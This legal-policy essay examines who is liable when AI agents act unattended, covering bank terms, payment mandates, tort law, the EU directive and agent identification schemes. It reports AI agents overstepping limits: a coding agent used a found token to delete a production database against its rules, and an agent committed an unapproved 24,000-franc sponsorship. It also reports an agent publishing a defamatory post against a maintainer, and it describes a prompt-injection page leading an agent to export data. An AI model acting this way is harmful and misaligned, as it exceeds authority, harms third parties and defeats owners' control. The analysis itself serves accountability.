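Banks began closing their sites to agents in mid-October 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase said on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from client accounts, and warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

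PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks block a customer's agent from logging in with the customer's credentials. An outside agent may see an account but not move money on its own. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card purchases. Some of the banks that bar agents from logging in still let them shop with the banks' cards. An agent might therefore be unable to pay the airline from a checking account but able to charge the same $900 to a card from the same bank.

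A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). At a conference in November, a panel discussed how banks might verify what shoppers had delegated to software. Banks built their fraud defences to recognise humans, and a legitimate agent and a thief's program can both present a valid password. Bank of America wants a person to approve payments before money leaves an account. It is also working with providers to help customers keep track of funds that agents move. Requiring approval would protect a user who is asleep, but the payment would have to wait until they woke up.

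Deposits give the banks another reason. In a report Albu cites, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. The economist is concerned because banks use this cheap money to fund lending.

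The same figures give customers a reason to distrust the restrictions. A household with $10,000 in an average checking account earns $10 a year, and an agent that moved the money could earn it $330 or more. Citi's new terms for outside agents exempt AI tools that Citi supplies. That gives customers who want an agent a reason to choose Citi's own, and Citi has little incentive to have that agent move their savings elsewhere. JPMorgan won't admit outside agents until it finishes building its own protective tools.

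Customers can also argue that liability makes banks invest in security. Banks now identify customers' browsers and analyse how customers type, and they adopted such checks in response to particular threats, losses or legal actions. A bank that can pass the loss to the customer has less reason to build the equivalent for agents. This argument is strong for theft, which a bank can often detect, but much weaker for overspending, because no fraud filter could have shown the bank that the user wanted to pay only $400.

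### New terms for customers who use agents anyway

Blocking doesn't catch every agent. *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News) reports that banks have detected personal agents working inside customers' accounts. In November, banks took up the question of who pays when that happens. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) summarises their message as telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

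Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. In it, Citi cautions customers not to use these agents. If a customer gives an agent their login anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does "as authorized by You". The same applies if the login is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed" to other people or agents. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even when the agent's actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions" from the customer.

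The agreement also makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent and checking that it stays within the authority it was given, which is "your responsibility and not Citi's". A customer who uses an agent overnight in order to be absent could hardly do this. The agreement defines agents broadly enough to cover software that takes "non-autonomous action" at a customer's request, which could include an ordinary budgeting app.

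The new section covers agents that use Citi's website and app. It doesn't seem to cover an agent that types a Citi card number into an airline's checkout page, so the usual card rules would apply to a dispute over that payment.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. From 24 November, requests that an AI tool submits "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank can restrict or block tools. Customers accept the change by continuing to use the service.

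Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2025) treats all of a delegate's actions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and makes the customer solely responsible for supervising the delegate. The bank wrote this rule for bookkeepers and relatives and has since extended it to software. The rule makes more sense for people, because a customer can choose a trustworthy bookkeeper, ask what they are doing and sue them if they steal.

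### Can a contract take the legal protection away?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement in which consumers waive the rights it gives them. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a bank also cannot use an agreement to make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation's limits allow. In 2021 the CFPB told banks in published answers that they could not rely on a contract that withdrew this protection from customers who had shared account details with a third party, although a customer might have given that third party actual authority.

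This leaves most of Citi's overspending term intact. The law already puts that loss on a consumer who furnished the login, so the contract doesn't take away any protection they had. The agreement also holds customers responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", which allows for any protection a court might find.

The term on leaked logins has no such qualification, and there the conflict is plain. A thief has no actual authority, and the consumer didn't give the thief the login. Citi can't create that authority by writing that it will "consider" the thief's payment authorised. If the ban on waivers works as intended, the consumer in the theft example still loses $50, not $900. The consumer's failure to monitor the agent shouldn't change that figure, because carelessness doesn't raise the liability limits.

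Citi's refusal to investigate raises a similar problem. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate promptly when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer. The bank may conclude that the customer's agent made the payment, but only after investigating.

Small businesses have less protection. The Act covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, while Citi's agreement also applies to sole proprietors and other small businesses. If someone steals the login of an agent that pays a florist's suppliers from a business account, the florist can't use the Act's ban on waivers. The florist would have to rely on commercial payments law, which gives much more weight to whether the bank followed the security procedure agreed with the customer.

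Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money, because a customer who reads that they must bear the loss may never file a claim. Customers who do file may find it hard to get a ruling that helps anyone else. The 2025 Wells Fargo agreement sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $850.

### What regulators have said

US regulators have said little in public. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives have raised the growth of agents with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment.

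In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Banks therefore wrote their autumn terms with little official direction.

That may be changing. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed reports that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies on agents are unfair. This scrutiny is compatible with welcoming the banks' blocks on agents, because a bank can have good security reasons to block agents and still have no right to charge a customer for a theft that happens after one gains access.

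### Google's signed mandates

The banks' complaint that they can't see what the customer authorised may have a technical solution. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with support from more than 60 companies. The protocol relies on "mandates", records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives a mandate can check that it was signed with that key and hasn't been changed since.

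If the user is present, the agent assembles a shopping cart, the merchant confirms the contents and price, and the user signs that exact purchase. An absent user can't do this, so the protocol has a separate "intent mandate" that the user signs in advance, setting out what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without going back to the user. The card network and the bank receive a further mandate that shows an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

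For the flight, the user would sign a mandate at 10 p.m. that allowed the agent to buy one ticket home for no more than $400 and expired at 8 a.m. When the agent tried to pay $900, software at the airline or the payment company could compare the price with the mandate and refuse. If the payment went through anyway, the user would have a signed record of the limit, which is far better evidence than a chat history that only the provider holds.

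The mandate shows that someone with the key approved a particular text at a particular time, but it proves less about what the user intended. If the agent drafted a mandate for "$4,000" and the tired user signed it without reading, the record would count against the user. Vague conditions also cause disputes, since an agent that booked a flight with a nine-hour layover might have complied with every word of a mandate for "a convenient flight under $400". A thief who controls the user's phone might also be able to sign a valid mandate.

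A mandate also doesn't decide who pays when a purchase violates its terms. The user might argue that a bank which received the $400 limit had notice that the agent had no authority to spend more. The cardholder in *Martin* had also sent American Express a limit, but lost. A court could distinguish the cases because a computer can check a signed limit before every payment, whereas in 1978 a clerk would have had to remember a letter. But the exception in Regulation E ends when the consumer says that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized", which fits a complete withdrawal of permission better than a spending cap. Unless the CFPB or a court treats a signed cap as notice, a user could prove that they never agreed to pay $900 and still be unable to recover the $500 above the limit from the bank.

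## Who is liable when an unattended agent harms a third party?

A stranger harmed by an agent has to rely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongs outside contracts. They never dealt with the user or the provider, so they have no card payment to dispute and no contract to sue on. Suppose the flight agent also tries to recover the deposit on a hotel room that the user no longer needs. The hotel refuses, and at 3 a.m. the agent posts a review that falsely accuses the owner of stealing the money. The owner loses bookings and wants compensation.

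A user who ran an ordinary product in an ordinary way has a good defence, though a weaker one if they gave the agent wide powers or ignored earlier problems. The provider is the more obvious target, but the third party would have to show that the product was defective or carelessly designed, and American law often doesn't allow compensation for lost income alone. Courts have decided little about such claims so far.

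### Negligence in choosing, instructing or supervising

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The hotel owner would have to show that the user owed them a duty of care, broke it, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. The user might have been careless in choosing the agent, instructing it or supervising it.

A user who picks a widely used travel service has probably chosen reasonably, but one who picks an experimental agent with a record of abusive messages is closer to a person who lends a car to a friend they know is drunk. A user can also create the danger by giving careless instructions, such as "get that deposit back, whatever it takes," or by giving the password to their review account to an agent that needs only a payment card.

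Absence counts against the user mainly on supervision, since anyone awake could have read the review before it went out. But the law requires only reasonable precautions. American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, which the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

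Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20,000 of damage in a night, an expected loss of $20. Almost anyone would value eight hours of sleep at more than that, so going to bed instead of watching the agent was reasonable. Switching on a setting that holds public posts until morning takes a few seconds, so leaving it off might be careless. The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that a court should look mainly at what the user did before going to bed. If the product had no such setting, the same reasoning counts against the provider, which could have built one.

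The agent's past behavior also affects the user's liability. If the agent posted an abusive review last week, harm is more likely and the user knows it. Absence no longer excuses a user who returns, reads a false review the agent posted and leaves it online, because leaving it there is the user's own decision.

### Vicarious liability and the missing intention

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. This vicarious liability would help the hotel owner, because it applies even if the employer was asleep at the time. However, it requires an employee who committed a wrong, and under the law, software cannot commit one. The doctrine still applies to employees who work with the software, so a travel company is liable if its employee carelessly set up the agent.

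In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wants the law to go further and treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that companies would otherwise replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software partly to escape responsibility for mistakes. He cites a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users could have checked them. This reasoning is persuasive for a company that publishes under its own name, but less so for a household. Someone who hires a removal firm isn't usually liable when the firm's driver hits a cyclist, because the firm is an independent contractor and the customer doesn't control how it works.

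Some legal wrongs also require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false. The sleeping user knew nothing about the review, so their absence could defeat such a claim. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules could shield the use of AI from liability, because current programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what reasonable care requires, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

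Ayres and Balkin point out that a program is not the responsible actor, so the standards would apply to the people and companies behind it. A court could examine their choices, including the choice to use AI at all. In copyright law, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether an AI company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of litigating each output separately. A company that had made sufficient efforts would be protected.

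This closes the gap over intention, but it doesn't tell a court how to divide the hotel owner's loss between the user and the provider. And some intention requirements exist to protect defendants. In American defamation law, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which leaves room for honest mistakes in public debate. An objective standard would weaken that protection for people who write with AI.

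*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) favors keeping the intent requirement and lists factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the law could then attribute the conduct to a developer, a deployer or a user without making the AI a legal person. The hotel owner could argue that a review written to punish a refusal was intentional. But a user who meant no harm might then be liable for an intentional wrong, which can lead to punitive damages and is often excluded from liability insurance.

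### Suing the company over a defective product

Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable to a stranger injured by its defective product. The defect may lie in the manufacturing, the design or the warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

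The user's absence tends to help this claim, because a company that sells an agent for overnight work would struggle to blame the harm on a customer who was asleep. The hotel owner could propose a simple alternative design in which the agent drafts public accusations but can't post them without approval.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that existing law needs adjustments, not replacement. Courts already deal with uncertainty about what caused a harm in medical malpractice cases, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the hotel owner, who would no longer need to show how the agent could have been designed better.

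The suggestion is hard to apply. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the manufacturer's other bottles, but every copy of a model is the same, so the court would need some other standard for "inadequate". The company's own rules for selecting data might supply one. The hotel owner would still have to get those rules and the data from the company, then show that the data led to the false review.

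American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. A false review consists of words, so the provider would argue that the complaint is about expression rather than design.

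A claimant who proves a defect may still get no compensation, because tort law usually excludes purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. Defamation is an exception, but it wouldn't cover an agent that cancels a stranger's reservation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* recommends extending negligence to economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. It also recommends adding to negligence the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the kind of failure that occurred. That would help a claimant who can't inspect the model.

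### What "product" means in the new EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and the companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026). These companies are liable without proof of fault if a defect causes injury, property damage or the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December.

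Suppose an agent with permission to tidy a shared family folder deletes a cousin's photographs. The cousin could claim the recovery costs from the provider, and perhaps from the developer if the model was a defective component. The cousin would have to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

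The user's absence hardly affects what a manufacturer owes the victim under the directive, which does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage. If the provider's defective software deleted the photographs, the provider can't pay the cousin less because the user was asleep, although it may be able to recover a share from the user afterwards.

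Even so, the directive would do little for the hotel owner, because it doesn't cover lost bookings on their own. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A business that substantially modifies such software and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who runs it at home generally can't. National law still governs claims that a user was careless, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI liability in 2025.

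### Closing off the defence that "the AI did it"

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes this as a bar on autonomy as a standalone defence. The law applies to users as well as companies, so neither the sleeping traveller nor the provider could use that defence.

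The statute doesn't make either of them liable. The hotel owner still has to prove a claim, and the defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault. The user can't use the agent's decision to post the accusation as a defence, but they can argue that they had no reason to expect a booking service to accuse anyone of theft.

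Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, expressed a similar view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to describing agents as if they broke loose with wills of their own. When a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, he argued, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. Hennis reports that Ferguson also claimed that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems had followed instructions.

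Brinsa (2026) emphasises in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the remarks have no legal force. They also don't make developers responsible for every misuse. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable merely because a customer could use its product to deceive.

The remarks do indicate how the FTC may use its existing powers. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan connects the remarks to an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation followed incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The hotel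 owner can't use the FTC Act to recover losses, because private individuals can't sue under it.

Other statutes fit an absent user poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are badly suited to autonomous agents. If an agent broke into the hotel's booking system overnight, the user's absence would be strong evidence that they didn't intend it. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the systems, but it exempts personal, non-professional use.

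### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Crane, describes the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

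PocketOS had authorised the coding task but not the deletion. Its rules and Cursor's barred the agent from taking destructive steps without a request, but the agent's token still made the deletion technically possible. Crane, who had created the token to manage web addresses, writes that Railway gave no warning that it allowed more than that. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious.

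This case fits poorly with Ferguson's claim that agents turn out to have followed instructions, since this agent broke them. Brinsa usefully notes that the agent violated its written rules while staying within the access it had.

Watching the agent would probably not have helped, because few people could notice and stop a deletion in nine seconds. Several companies could have prevented it in advance:

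- PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent and stored its own backup with another company.
- Cursor could have blocked the command, as its advertised guardrails against destructive actions suggested it would.
- Railway could have delayed the deletion. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo one, but requests from software took effect immediately.

Railway had the simplest remedy, and it extended the 48-hour delay to software requests within days. In an American court, the rental firms generally couldn't use that change to prove that the earlier design was careless or defective. If Railway denied that a delay was feasible, though, they might use the change to show that it was.

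The agent also wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. Crane gives this great weight, but it is weaker evidence than the record of commands, because a model asked to explain an action generates a plausible account that may not describe what led to the action.

Finding a responsible party was easy, since PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic are all known companies. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and Railway later recovered the data. The rental firms would find it harder to get compensation. Their contracts with PocketOS may limit what it owes them. They have no contracts with the other three companies, and they lost working time and business but suffered no injury. The EU directive wouldn't help them, because it covers only individuals and excludes data used for work.

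### An attack from an agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026 an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh considers the roughly 1,100-word post defamatory. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents continuously on their own computers.

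A person who said they operated the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A file describing the agent's personality contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God", but also contained an instruction not to be an asshole.

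The operator had authorised the agent to publish, though apparently not to attack anyone. Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. His best evidence that the agent was unattended is its activity record, which The Shamblog describes as 59 continuous hours of activity, with the attack eight hours in.

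The operator could have stopped the post by requiring approval before publication. After it appeared, they told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for another six days. Leaving it running counts against them more than their original absence, because by then they knew what the agent could do. No other party was as well placed to intervene. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies saw everything the agent did. OpenClaw's developers had released software that other people could run without their involvement.

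For a defamation claim, Shambaugh would need to identify a false statement of fact, and an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion. He would also have to show that the operator was at least negligent. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure in the dispute, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Not having read the post would help the operator under that standard, though a court might consider it reckless to tell a combative agent to answer critics on its own.

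To sue, Shambaugh would first need to identify the person who deployed the agent, whom the AI Incident Database still lists as unknown. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He could file a claim against an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, disclose what it knew. Few volunteers would pay for that, and the account details might be false.

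Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the central problem with agents is that they can act without a human officeholder whom the law can find, question and replace. Corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through such people. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but that doesn't help a victim who can't find anyone to sue. An agent identifier might help.

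### Finding the step where the agent went wrong

Yao proposes that courts examine the step that caused the harm, using the activity log, instead of classifying the whole incident. There are four things to check:

- whether a human set an overall goal
- whether the log shows a chain of smaller goals or tool uses that connects it to the harmful step
- whether that step fell within the agent's stated functions and permissions
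- whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, without confirmation

Liability then depends on five familiar ideas. One is the user's *control* over the agent's method. When the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the method, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Another is *authorisation*, meaning what the user permitted. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the networking but not the expense, so Yao would look to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or confirmation.

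*Deviation* matters when the agent abandons the user's goal for another. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", such as taking the delivery van to visit friends in another city. An employer isn't vicariously liable for a frolic, and Yao would make the agent's developer strictly liable for this kind of deviation. *Reliance* applies when a person acts on an agent's advice. They share the blame if they ignored a clear instruction to check the advice, but less of it if the product hid how uncertain the advice was. *Foreseeability* doesn't require anyone to predict the exact mistake. A company can anticipate that an agent with publishing rights may publish something harmful, even if it can't predict who will be harmed.

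In the PocketOS case, according to the log, the agent made the deletion while trying to fix the login problem as part of its coding task. It used an unauthorised method to pursue that task rather than adopting a new goal, and it took an irreversible step without confirmation. The framework would therefore point towards liability for the companies that allowed this, with some blame for PocketOS if it had been careless with the token.

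For the OpenClaw attack, Yao would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer could still bear the main liability if the system let an agent publish damaging claims without permissions or review. Yao accepts that a user who knowingly switches to autonomous mode takes on a larger share of fault, but denies that "send replies autonomously" permits an agent to defame people.

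If a user is treated like a customer who hires a contractor, the less they specify, the better their defence, because they control less. A traveller who typed "sort out my trip" could be safer from liability than one who gave careful instructions about the deposit. This matters less with human contractors, because the customer can be liable for choosing badly and the injured person can usually sue the contractor. With an AI agent, the approach works only if there is a company that can be held liable, and for self-hosted OpenClaw there may not be one.

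The framework also depends on logs that a potential defendant often controls. Yao would let courts draw adverse conclusions when logs are missing or incomplete. That is a sensible response to a provider that deletes its records, but it doesn't help when nobody has identified the operator. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

### Should the user or the company pay?

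The argument for making the user pay is that the traveller stood to get the deposit back, and chose to use an agent and go to sleep. The hotel owner had no say in either decision. If users never paid, they would have little reason to restrict what their agents could do.

The reply is that a user who chooses to delegate doesn't choose everything that results. The removal firm's customer also benefits from the work, but doesn't usually pay for the cyclist's injuries. The argument for user liability is much stronger against someone like MJ Rathbun's operator. Unlike an ordinary customer of a travel service, that operator assembled the agent, gave it a combative character, told it not to ask questions and kept it running after the attack.

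The argument for holding the provider liable is that customers can't predict how the agent will behave. A traveller can't inspect the model or test how it responds when a hotel refuses a refund. The provider can run that test thousands of times, stop the agent from making public accusations, and set its prices to cover the cost of the remaining accidents. Provider liability seems right for a finished consumer product.

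Companies can answer that a customer may have disabled the safeguards or supplied false information, that they can't foresee every use, and that heavy liability would drive useful agents off the market. Herbosch gives some support to the last concern by including benefits to people other than the seller among the features of AI that call for adjusting the law. These arguments support reducing a company's share when the customer misused the product, but they don't justify leaving the hotel owner with the loss when the agent did exactly the kind of unattended work the company advertised.

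A court can divide fault between the user and the company, as the jury did in *Benavides*. In some American states, the hotel owner could then collect the full amount from either of them and leave the two to settle their shares. This rule protects the owner if the traveller has no money and the company does. It doesn't help a stranger harmed by a self-hosted agent if the operator is the only defendant and can't pay. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance so that the people they injure can be compensated, but people who run AI agents face no comparable general requirement.

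## How can an agent's actions be traced to a responsible person?

To trace an agent's action to a person, an investigator has to find out which agent acted, who authorised it and what it did. An agent identifier is a machine-readable mark that shows which agent is acting. A delegation credential is a signed record of who authorised the agent, for what and until when. An activity log records the agent's inputs, actions and results.

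Engineers already know how to make all of these, because companies have long needed them for employees and ordinary software. But standards for agents are still at an early stage, and many agents log in with their user's password. The airline's records would then show that the user bought a $900 ticket at 2 a.m., with no sign that software was involved. An agent that someone runs anonymously at home may leave no link to a person. Scott Shambaugh faces this problem with the agent that attacked him in a blog post.

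### The 2024 proposals

Two 2024 papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out the idea of identifying individual agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governing agents requires knowing where, why, how and by whom they are used. They proposed that agents carry identifiers, companies keep activity logs, and software monitor agents as they work. An identifier could be a line in the request an agent sends to an airline's booking system. It could come with an "agent card" listing the agent's goal and permissions, the tools it can use, test results for the underlying model, and the companies and user behind it.

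In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifying each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one user's session, rather than only the product as a whole. Two sessions with the same travel product can behave quite differently if one user gave reckless instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. Aviation regulators similarly need to know which particular Boeing 747 had a fault, so each aircraft has its own tail number. The suggested ID has one part for the system and one for the instance. It would link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

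The provider would normally issue the ID, because it runs the agent and handles everything the agent sends. It could sign the ID digitally so that others can detect a forgery, and tie it to particular messages so that nobody can attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Even a signed ID can be inaccurate, for example if the provider links to outdated documentation, so the other party still has to decide whether to trust the provider.

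The ID need not name the user. Like a number plate, it can be readable by any witness even though few people can connect it to a name. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests including the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps letting only government authorities see it. In the false review example, the hotel owner would see which provider ran the agent and could report the ID, and the provider could then look up the account.

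An identifier can also help stop an agent while its user is asleep. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. The forums report its ID to the provider, which investigates and may shut it down. The forums could warn the user instead, but the paper presents IDs as a useful backup when users are careless or rarely supervise their agents. The hotel owner's complaint at 3 a.m. could therefore reach someone able to stop the agent, if the provider answers complaints at that hour.

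*Visibility into AI Agents* describes an activity log that would record what goes into the agent, such as the user's instructions and search results, and what comes out, such as booking requests. It could also record the agent's reasoning and changes to its memory. The agent's provider can log the whole sequence. An airline that receives a booking request can log only its own part, but it knows more about what the request led to. Detailed logs cost more and expose more about the user, so they are easier to justify for riskier work. In 2024, some companies offered business customers a service without logs, and Google's version kept records for only 72 hours.

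Both papers were cautious about making any of this compulsory. *IDs for AI Systems* recommended limited experiments and argued that services should still admit agents without an ID, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make.

### When users run agents themselves

These arrangements depend on a provider. Someone who runs open-source software on their own computer controls the identifier and the log, if either exists, and can delete both. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes how users might also combine systems from several companies, each of which would see too little to justify monitoring its own part. The operator behind the attack on Shambaugh later did something similar.

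The paper suggests relying instead on the businesses that such an agent depends on. A cloud company that rents out computing power could ask its largest customers to prove that their agents carry identifiers, although this would miss an agent running on a single laptop. Banks, shops and websites could refuse agents without an identifier, at least for risky actions. To make this workable for hobbyists, an independent body could issue identifiers automatically and for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with certificates that secure websites.

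That comparison is imperfect because a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, but not who that person is. A similar identifier for agents would let GitHub recognise an agent it had already banned, but Shambaugh could learn the operator's name only if the issuer had checked it. Requiring that check would make operators traceable, but it would also prevent people from using their own agents on such sites without proving their identity to someone.

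An agent can also avoid the requirement by clicking through a website's ordinary pages as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest that services ask for proof of a human identity before high-risk actions. They also warn that strict rules could push people towards a few large providers, whose logging might be invasive. A gentler incentive would be to consider whether the agent carried an identifier when deciding its operator's liability. This might persuade a careful hobbyist who expects to answer for accidents, but it offers little to someone who expects to stay anonymous.

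### How a delegation credential works

An agent that uses its user's login impersonates the user. In an example from Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a malicious web page tricks such an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's security records show an employee with proper access running an ordinary export.

A partial remedy has existed since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published RFC 8693. Under this specification, a single token (a piece of data that software presents instead of a password) can name both the person who delegated a task and the software acting for them. The company's records would then show the employee and the agent separately.

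South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller design. It extends OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app read your airline bookings without learning your airline password, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who you are. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline, so it suits an absent user well. For the flight, the process would go like this:

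1. The user signs in to a service that can vouch for them, such as their Google account, and receives a token that confirms their identity.
2. The user registers the agent with that service, so that others can look up what it is. The provider could do this in the background when it creates the agent.
3. The user signs a delegation token that allows this agent to buy one ticket home for at most $400 before 8 a.m. The token refers to the user's and the agent's own tokens, which ties it to the two of them.
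4. The agent presents the delegation token to the airline with its booking request.
5. The airline's software checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the user has withdrawn permission. It then compares the price with the limit, and refuses the sale at $900.
6. If the user changes their mind at midnight, they can revoke the token.

The user completes every required step before going to sleep. But for revocation to work, the airline has to check the token's status just before the sale. If it relies on a check from an hour earlier, it may accept a token the user has since cancelled. A short expiry time limits how long a cancelled token could still be accepted.

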